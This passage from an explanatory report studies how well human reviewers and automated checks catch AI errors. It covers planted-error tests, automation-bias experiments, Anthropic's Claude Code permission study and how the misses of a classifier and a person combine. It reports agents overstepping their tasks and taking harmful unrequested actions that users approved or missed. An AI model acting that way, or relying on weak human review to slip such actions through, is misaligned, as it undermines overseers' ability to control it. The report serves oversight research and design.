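The planted errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged 34% to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Chen and colleagues found that errors a language model writes on request can also look artificial. The assistant's own past mistakes are more realistic, but a collection of them includes only those that someone noticed. Testers can add subtler errors that specialists found by checking old drafts against the sources. To measure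 false alarms, they also need drafts that they have verified to be correct.

The share of drafts with errors in a test should stay close to the real rate, which limits how quickly the test can produce results. If a clerk reads 100 drafts a day and 3% contain a planted error, it takes about 33 working days to collect results on 100 planted errors. Planting errors in 30% of drafts would shorten this to about three days, but the test would no longer reflect the clerk's normal work.

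Reviewers should know that the program exists but not which drafts are planted, so planted drafts must arrive through the same queue, in the same format and at the same times as the others. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who meets threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that no test image was present. A clerk who flags a real error and learns that it wasn't a test could likewise assume the draft is sound, so someone should examine every flagged draft.

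Nobody should be harmed if a reviewer approves a planted error. At the bank, software can hold the approved draft and return the original version, without the planted error, for review. A hospital should keep planted errors out of live patient records, because another doctor might read one before the software removes it.

Staff also need protection from conclusions that the data can't support. TSA policy requires managers to check projection scores every month and send screeners below a target for more training. At the European airport, screeners saw an average of 345 projected images in six months, or fewer than 60 a month. A monthly score based on so few images would fall short of even the lowest reliability standard. Rewarding a high catch rate alone would encourage clerks to reject everything. And if most reviewers miss the same error, the cause is more likely to be the screen or the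 workload, and retraining one clerk won't fix either.

The number of planted errors determines the precision of the result. For a catch rate *p* measured on *n* errors, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

If reviewers catch 60 of 100 errors, the margin of error is plus or minus 9.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Even if the false alarm rate of 10% were exact, *d′* could lie between 1.28 and 1.81. Halving the margin would require a test with 400 errors. Dividing 100 errors among ten clerks gives a fair estimate for the team, but each clerk's own result would have a margin of about 30 points.

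### Randomized trials

A randomized trial can show whether the AI's draft itself misleads reviewers, which planted errors alone cannot show. The bank could prepare a correct and an incorrect draft for each of 40 customer questions and have a computer randomly choose which version each clerk sees. The share of incorrect drafts that clerks reject is the catch rate, and the share of correct drafts they reject is the false alarm rate. Because both versions answer the same question, neither set of drafts covers harder cases.

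A third group should answer the questions without a draft. Suppose these clerks get 80% right, while those who see an incorrect draft get only 60% right. The incorrect drafts have then lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, which suggests automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. Without the third group, the bank couldn't tell whether clerks made errors because of this bias or because they didn't know the fee schedule.

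*Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyzes decisions about whether to accept AI advice using *d′*, which measures how well a person tells correct advice from incorrect advice, and a criterion, which measures how readily they accept it. In its model, a tendency to accept advice improves results if the AI is more accurate than the person, and can harm them if the person is more accurate. A trial with an unrealistically poor AI would therefore penalize people for a tendency that improves their results at work.

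Participants in a trial know that someone is watching them and may have no customers waiting. If half the drafts are wrong, they will soon notice and become suspicious. A trial is useful for comparing conditions, such as two screen layouts, but reviewers may catch a different share of errors in their everyday work.

### A blind second review

In a second review, another person rereads a sample of drafts that the first reviewer has judged. This tests whether the first reviewer catches mistakes the assistant actually makes, rather than planted errors. As in the cardiology study, the second reviewer should not know the first verdict. The sample should include some rejected drafts, because a sample of only approved ones would reveal the verdict.

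Suppose clerks read 10,000 drafts and reject 300, of which 240 contain an error. A second reviewer examines 500 of the 9,700 approved drafts and finds errors in 10, or 2%. That suggests about 194 of the approved drafts contain errors, which gives a catch rate of 240 ÷ (240 + 194), or 55%. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 10 drafts with missed errors. The 95% confidence interval for the 2% runs from about 1.0% to 3.7%, which puts the catch rate between about 40% and 72%.

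The second reviewer also misses errors, so the first reviewer's measured catch rate is too high. If the second reviewer finds only 70% of the errors in the sample, and finds 10, the sample contains about 14, and the first reviewer's estimated catch rate falls to about 46%. Worse, both reviewers may miss the same errors, for example because both trust an outdated fee schedule. Giving the second reviewer more time and access to the original records would help, as would choosing someone from another department.

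A second review can catch errors as well as test the first reviewer. Becker and colleagues describe conflicting evidence on whether having two people search reduces the tendency to miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into the work gave no higher sensitivity than double screening.

### Following up outcomes

Customers' complaints, refunds and corrected records show what happened after a reviewer approved an output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as reducing the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a reviewer who catches 90% of typing errors but misses every wrong dosage is failing, though their overall catch rate might look excellent.

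Many errors never produce a complaint. A customer who is wrongly told that the transaction charge is 23.99% may just use another card. Other harms take years to appear or have several possible causes. Airports, for example, can't reasonably wait for real bombs to test their screeners.

Outcome records also don't show what would have happened without review. If complaints fall after a bank introduces human review, the reason may be that the assistant improved in the same month. And when a clerk rejects a draft, nobody learns whether it would have led to a complaint. For low-risk questions, the bank could send a random share of drafts without review and compare the complaints. A hospital couldn't ethically do this with drug doses, so it would have to combine outcome records with one of the other methods.

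### What a reviewer needs

Even a careful reviewer can have a low catch rate. Burugupalli and colleagues consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. Gaube and colleagues add the skill to interpret the information.

The time reviewers have is the easiest thing to check. A clerk with 400 drafts to read in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with expertise in the subject had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Fatigue matters too. The European Union limits continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage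 Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over that time.

Reviewers need to see the information behind a draft as well as the draft itself. If the search software fetched last year's fee schedule and the screen doesn't show the date, even a conscientious clerk will approve the wrong charge. Competence is harder to maintain than to establish, because people who mostly approve a machine's work get less practice doing it themselves. A randomized trial can show what reviewers lack. If doubling their time raises the catch rate but adding the source documents doesn't, the workload is the problem.

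A reviewer can spot an error but lack the authority to stop it, so authority requires a different test. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. Testers can also follow each flagged draft to the end of the process. If a supervisor releases a flagged draft anyway to clear the queue, the company should count it as a miss, because the safeguard failed even though the reviewer caught the error.

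## How often do human reviewers catch the AI's errors?

In recent experiments, people caught between 14% and 82% of the errors in an AI system's output. They did worst when one dangerous command appeared in a long series of routine ones, and best when a number had a wrong digit and the correct number was on the same screen. Most of these experiments used paid volunteers, advice that researchers had altered or written themselves, or far more errors than a working system makes. A bank therefore can't assume that its own clerks would catch errors at similar rates.

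### Dangerous commands in Claude Code

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask the programmer for permission before each edit or command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action, would make most of these decisions instead of the programmer. The post supported the change with an experiment comparing the classifier with people.

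Anthropic used a research firm to hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, and would have allowed only six of those the testers rejected. With this many testers, chance could shift the testers' rejection rate by only about two percentage points in either direction.

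About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, if approving harmless commands becomes a habit, the catch rate should decline.

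In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, but most commands are safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Users' settings are stronger evidence that people avoid reviewing commands. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

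#### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic ran the experiment and published the results in the same post where it made its classifier the default. It also benefits if customers let its agents work longer without interruption. The figures may still be right, but no one without a stake in the result appears to have repeated the test.

The testers had less reason to be careful than real users because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command would not have damaged anything of theirs. But people who know someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual.

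Testers also didn't know what the user wanted, as a real user would. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post, reports that a previous version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from employees' real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Someone who typed "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) knows whether they meant to allow overwriting shared history. The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, so it didn't test the cases where this knowledge helps most.

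Anthropic hasn't published the testers' false alarm rate. A tester who rejected 13.6% of all commands at random would have had the same catch rate without being able to recognize danger. If the testers rejected 3% of safe commands, the overall rejection rate in ordinary use, their sensitivity *d′* would be about 0.8, which is better than guessing but only about half the 1.53 of the two reviewers in the earlier example. Their criterion *c* would be about 1.5, which would mean they were very reluctant to reject anything.

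Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. But users had chosen their own mode, so the difference could come partly from the kind of work people did in each. In addition, a model graded the harm, and the sample left out unflagged sessions.

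#### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Two other sources suggest that the low catch rate isn't limited to Anthropic's testers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people review carefully. The respondents weren't a representative sample, and people may understate their own carelessness.

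*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of single commands. A rejected plan may not contain an error, because the user may prefer another approach. But the difference shows that Claude Code can get people to read and object when it asks them less often and about something they care about. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions in high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if a person who reviews a few important actions does better than the testers did.

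### Checking numbers against a table

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), cited in the International AI Safety Report 2026, describes an experiment with a task closer to what clerks do when they check drafts against a fee schedule. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker had to decide whether it was correct. Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. The researchers wrote the statements themselves to control where the errors were.

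Workers caught 82% of errors where the number itself was wrong, for example because of swapped digits, and about 77% of errors where the number came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors where they had to apply the written rules to see that a number didn't qualify.

The 31% seems more likely to reflect confusion about the accounting rules than automation bias. In another table, the AI's number was correct, but to see why, a worker had to know the difference between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% accepted it. Most would have accepted it if they had simply trusted the AI, whereas workers who didn't understand the rules could make mistakes in both directions. Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the numbers without suggestions, so their experiment can't separate excessive trust from ignorance of the rules.

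Four of the seven scored tables had a wrong suggestion. A company would stop using an AI that made that many errors. People are more likely to miss targets that are rare, so the same workers would probably have caught fewer errors if only one suggestion in fifty had been wrong.

### Judging answers on unfamiliar subjects

A reviewer can check a number against a table without knowing much about the subject, but judging a legal or medical answer takes more knowledge. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone, then discussed the question with an OpenAI model from 2023, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Before the experiment, it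 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

Every participant therefore had one question on which the model had been wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) answered it correctly. Random guessing would have given 50%. The 37.5% overstates how often participants caught the error, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation and the participant only had to agree with it. Another 12 participants had found no useful information, had entered the opposite of what they meant, already knew the answer or had looked it up elsewhere. The other 40, or 21% of all participants, recognized the mistake by questioning the model, often because it contradicted itself.

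The published overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants also rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. They were less accurate than the model alone, which scored 75%.

These participants had a median of seven minutes per question and no other sources. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each and about 20 minutes of online research per question. Before researching each question, the freelancers saw a stronger model's answer, which was again right 75% of the time. Afterward they were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and each one that a reviewer confirms can make the conclusion seem more reliable.

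A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. On average they were right 73% of the time, about the same as the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, but their scores varied much more. Two did better than everyone in the larger group, and two did worse than nearly everyone in it. Seeing the AI's answers may have brought both strong and weak researchers closer to the AI's own accuracy, though a group of ten is too small to establish this.

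### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

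Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored each doctor's reasoning. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice.

The diagnoses allow a rough estimate of the catch rate, which neither figure measures directly. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, doctors were still right in about 62% of those cases (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). Using the trial's adjusted difference of 18.3 points, the estimate is about 54%. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, so some of these doctors never saw an error.

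The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without its recommendations. Three wrong answers in six is also far more than a hospital would tolerate.

### Experts doing their own work

Many of the people in these studies were judging something outside their job. Ziadeh and Knoche argue in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) that this mismatch explains much of the automation bias researchers have found. They compared nine studies that found such bias with four that didn't. In all four studies without the bias, experts did a task that matched their work.

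Five of the studies that found bias recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them unfamiliar jobs such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested experts on tasks unlike their own. Three had experts doing realistic work and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These add up to ten, so the survey seems to have counted one study twice.) Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with nothing at stake do the minimum, which might also be true of Anthropic's testers.

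Two newer medical trials had similar results. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical AI system, though they often described the hallucinations as mild. The 6.5% excludes any they didn't notice. Cardiologists overseeing the system in the trial identified hallucinations most of the time, and doctor and AI together made fewer errors.

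*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot in real consultations. If doctors had been copying its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors who didn't have the chatbot. Software trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance. The doctors apparently still made their own assessments, though the comparison doesn't show whether they noticed the chatbot's errors.

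The clearest evidence against relying on expertise alone comes from radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

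| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the share of wrong AI suggestions that radiologists overcame, but even the most experienced group followed the suggestion or made another error in more than half of these cases. Radiologists read mammograms routinely, so familiarity with the task doesn't by itself prevent bias. They knew that no patient depended on their answers, so it's unclear how much real stakes would have helped.

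### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have the expertise to catch an AI system's legal errors and a strong reason to look for them. A lawyer who signs a US court filing vouches for its legal arguments and can be fined if they have no basis. Yet courts keep receiving filings that cite cases an AI system made up. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early example, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that relied on six decisions ChatGPT had invented.

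In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at another firm, who worked it into the final text. About 9 of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. Nobody at either firm had checked the citations before filing. The special master, a private lawyer the court had appointed to handle the dispute, found some of them persuasive at first and discovered the problem only by looking them up.

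These cases show that a professional's signature doesn't guarantee a review. They are weaker evidence of how well lawyers detect errors when they do check. The usual failure is that nobody checks whether a cited case exists, even though this takes a minute in a legal database and a lawyer who did it would catch nearly every invented case.

The number of cases doesn't give a catch rate either, because courts don't see the errors that lawyers correct before filing. Suppose courts have identified 1,000 filings with invented citations. The catch rate would be 99% if lawyers had removed invented citations from another 99,000 drafts, but only 50% if they had done so for another 1,000. Some invented citations probably also go unnoticed in court.

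The count can also rise while lawyers get better at catching errors. If ten times as many lawyers use AI and the share of errors they miss falls by half, the number of bad filings will still grow fivefold. The count also rises because judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for these errors.

### Can a weak reviewer do harm?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that most rely on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't do well. The requirement also gives agencies a reason to adopt algorithms that would otherwise be unacceptable, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes, and it lets agencies blame that person when something goes wrong. Green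 would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

The catch rates above support the first part of this argument, at least for people who approve many outputs in a row. It is harder to establish whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems, because nobody can observe what the same agencies would have done without the rules.

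Defenders of human review argue that it has purposes besides catching errors. A named official can explain a decision to the person it affects, answer for it and change it. The GDPR, for example, gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

This reply is strongest for appeals. Someone who appeals has usually noticed a possible error and can supply facts that the system lacked, so the official doesn't have to find one bad decision among hundreds of good ones. Errors are also likely more common among appealed decisions than among decisions in general. So appeals can work well even where routine approval catches few errors. But many errors never lead to an appeal or a complaint.

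Accountability is a weaker reason for keeping a reviewer when the reviewer has no realistic chance of finding the error. A clerk with 60 seconds per draft can take the blame for a wrong answer, but blaming the clerk won't prevent the next one. A company that keeps such a reviewer for accountability shouldn't also count the review as protection against errors.

Anthropic found in its experiment that people approved most dangerous commands, so it replaced their approval with a classifier. Following Green's argument, one could also ask whether the agent should be able to run such commands at all. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior, but notes that the classifier missed 11% of the commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

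### What raises or lowers the catch rate

The difficulty of checking matters at least as much as the reviewer's attitude. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more often when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations of the AI's reasoning don't consistently help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It is therefore safer to give the reviewer the source than the AI's account of it.

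People reject fewer suggestions when each rejection creates extra work. Beck and colleagues required half their workers to enter the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. These workers missed more errors than those who only had to click, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. In signal detection terms, the extra typing seems mainly to have raised the threshold for flagging. A bank that makes clerks fill in a form for every rejected draft can expect them to reject fewer drafts, whether right or wrong.

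Workers who were more skeptical of AI caught more of its errors. Beck and colleagues had asked 1,230 of their workers about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. The half with less favorable attitudes were also more accurate, although they rejected more correct suggestions. Seeing the AI make mistakes early in the task didn't have the same effect. Workers whose first three suggestions were all wrong did no better on the rest than workers whose first three were all right.

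Bonuses for accuracy made little difference. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of workers, and accuracy didn't improve. The sum may have been too small, but even a larger bonus can't help a reviewer who doesn't know how to recognize the error. Recchia and colleagues found that some freelancers became more confident in wrong answers even with $15 at stake for each correct one.

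Training in the subject may help reviewers more than training in AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with about 20 radiology residents, the more advanced trainees had roughly one-eleventh the odds of showing automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller. The doctors in Pakistan had all taken a course on AI's weaknesses, but wrong advice still lowered their scores.

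Time pressure and trust in the agent also affect how closely people look, according to the 18 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed and the 115 they surveyed. Having users write rules in advance isn't an easy fix, because in Yan's experiment such rules blocked fewer of the agent's oversteps than approving each action did.

A second opinion can help reviewers focus on the right cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT, three of them with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is and a green, yellow or red light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights are themselves an automated check,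 so the improvement isn't due to human vigilance alone, and the trial doesn't show what happens when a light is wrong.

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried a simpler form of second opinion by having some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. These participants were more accurate when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. In the second experiment, a list of AI-written research questions didn't help, perhaps because specialists judged only about 40% of them likely to be useful.

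Reviewers may also do better if they form their own view before they see the AI's. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which this order led to more accurate decisions, and people relied more on the AI's recommendation when they saw it first. At the bank, a clerk would look up the charge in the fee schedule before opening the AI's draft. This process takes almost as long as answering the customer without AI, so the bank would probably reserve it for questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

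## How much protection do an automated check and a human reviewer give together?

Suppose the bank's grounding check misses 20% of errors and its clerks miss 40%. If the errors that the check misses are no harder for clerks than other errors, 8% of all errors (20% × 40%) get past both. But some errors are hard for both to catch, so more than 8% are likely to reach customers.

### Errors that are hard for both

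Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the correct formula, which they applied to breast X-rays that a person reads with a computer's help. If the two judge each case separately, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their miss rates, then

*P*(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two miss rates tend to be high on the same errors, and negative if each safeguard is good at catching what the other misses.

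At the bank, half the errors might be wrong numbers and half might be missing conditions, such as an answer that all transfers are free when only domestic ones are.

| Kind of error | Check misses | Clerks miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Missing condition | 35% | 70% | 24.5% |
| All errors | 20% | 40% | 12.5% |

Multiplying the check's miss rate by the reviewer's is correct within each row, which covers a single kind of error, but not for the averages. Multiplying the averages gives 8%, while 12.5% of errors actually get past both. The difference of 4.5 percentage points is the covariance between the two miss rates. If the check instead missed 35% of wrong numbers and 5% of missing conditions, its average miss rate would still be 20%, but only 3.5% of errors would get past both. A check adds the most protection when it catches the errors that reviewers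 tend to miss.

Knowing only the two average miss rates, the bank can conclude only that between 0% and 20% of errors get past both. To narrow this range, it has to test the check and the clerks on the same known errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that people and AI models tend to fail differently because they learn in different ways. It also argues that a company has to measure whether they do, because the way it organizes the review can easily destroy the reviewer's independence. A shared source, such as an outdated fee schedule, can destroy it too.

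### The overlap in Anthropic's experiment

In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command, and the company's classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only the tester or only the classifier stopped. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Person rejected it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
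| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands (11.0%), and the person alone missed 910. If either could stop a command, 110 (10.4%) would still have gone through, six fewer than with the classifier alone.

Had the testers' misses been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that it missed, or about 16, but they caught 6. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) writes the covariance in terms of a correlation coefficient *ρ*:

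covariance = *ρ* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

The correlation here is weak (*ρ* is about 0.09), but it removed more than half of the little protection that the testers could have added.

These figures are calculated from Anthropic's counts. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 11%. The whole interval is below 13.6%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall. But the interval treats every command as a separate case, and Anthropic's post doesn't say how many different commands there were. If the 116 misses were repeats of a few commands, the evidence is weaker. The testers also judged the commands without seeing the classifier's verdicts, so the counts don't show how well people do when they work with a classifier.

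### Who has the last word

The 10.4% applies only if either safeguard can stop a command on its own. A company may instead send people only the commands that the classifier has flagged and let them release those commands. If the testers had received the 937 blocked commands and decided as they did in the experiment, they would have released 800. Together with the 116 that the classifier allowed, 916 commands would have run, slightly more than the 910 that would have run with no classifier.

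People would probably be more careful with a command that software had just blocked. Claude Code also limits how often they have to decide. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission, and Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. To take one of these actions, users have to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

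The bank faces the same choice. In the first section's example, the check flagged 40 of 50 bad drafts. If the bank withholds everything flagged, 10 bad drafts reach customers. If clerks review the flagged drafts and mistakenly release a fifth of the bad ones, 18 reach customers. The review may still be worthwhile, because clerks can also release the 95 good drafts the check flagged by mistake. But it then serves to correct false alarms, and the bank shouldn't count it as extra protection against errors.

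### When reviewers see the check's verdict

Once reviewers see the verdict, they no longer judge separately. Strigini and colleagues use a different formula for a reviewer who makes the final decision with the check's output in view:

*P*(error gets through) = *P*(check catches) × *P*(person misses, if the check catches) + *P*(check misses) × *P*(person misses, if the check misses)

A company has to measure both of the human reviewer's miss rates while the reviewer is using the automated check, because seeing its verdict can change those rates.

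Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, found a large change in human decisions. They gave 20 professional readers breast X-rays from 60 patients, half of whom had cancer, together with the output of software that marks suspicious areas. They deliberately chose many cancers the software had missed. Another 19 readers saw the same X-rays without the output.

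| What the software did | Cancers caught by readers who saw its output | Cancers caught by readers who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

This type of software put about two marks on an average patient's X-rays, and most were false alarms, so readers may have taken an unmarked X-ray as a sign of health. They may have searched it less thoroughly, or noticed something doubtful and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. The same habit helped when patients were healthy. Readers correctly cleared 94% of healthy patients with unmarked X-rays, compared with 88% without the software.

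Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Excluding those six, the catch rates for unmarked cancers were 33% and 54%. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. The software also missed two-thirds of the cancers in this test, far more than the readers had learned to expect.

A clerk may likewise assume that a draft without a flag is sound. Improving the check may not help much, depending on which additional errors it catches. Strigini and colleagues give an example, with made-up but realistic numbers, in which readers using software miss 18.9% of cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to miss easy cancers, which are 90% of the total, lowers the readers' miss rate only to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowers it to 17.1%. Even with perfect software, readers would still miss 16.6%,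 because they sometimes dismiss a cancer that the software has marked.

False alarms also use up reviewers' time. At two minutes each, the 135 flagged drafts in the bank's example would take a clerk four and a half hours, more than three of them on good drafts. The cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues suggests that reviewers could start with the claims a checker rejects under every search method. Of the claims that their checker rejected under all four methods, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of those it rejected under only one.

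Reviewers may rely less on an automated check if they see its evidence but not its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate, some with help from an AI fact-checker built at Google DeepMind. The results below cover sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. People who saw only its search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when its verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. Adding the verdict and its reasoning helped more when the fact-checker was right, but lowered people's accuracy when it was wrong.

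In a later round, when the participants had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy. The version with the verdict, reasoning and confidence score made them less accurate overall.

### Choosing what people review

If clerks can't read every draft, the bank could send them the ones the check is least confident about. This works only if the check tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this for content moderation, in which a model decides whether a text is harmful. The benchmark has about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. Hu ranked each model's verdicts by confidence, set aside the least confident half for human review, and measured the error rate in the half that remained automated. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

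| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate in the automated half | Share of errors that no reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | about 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | about 24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | about 32% | 24.7% | about 38% |

Choosing items for review at random would miss half the errors. Choosing them by the model's confidence caught more errors with every model, but the improvement was much smaller with OLMo, which missed 54% of the harmful items, and many of its mistakes had high confidence scores.

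A vendor's claim that its confidence scores are accurate doesn't show that they are useful for choosing what a human should review. All the general-purpose models were overconfident, and a standard correction shrank the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But the correction rescales the scores without changing their order, so reviewers would get the same items. Before the correction, OLMo had the smallest gap of the five models that Hu ranked, yet Gemma's confidence was far more useful for choosing what to review.

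The benchmark measures which errors reviewers would receive, but not how many they would catch. If they caught 60% of the errors in their half and introduced none, Gemma's overall error rate would fall from 17.3% to about 9.4%. Reviewing half of all outputs is also a lot of work. The models in the table are small and old by late-2026 standards, and a grounding check's confidence may not rank its errors equally well.

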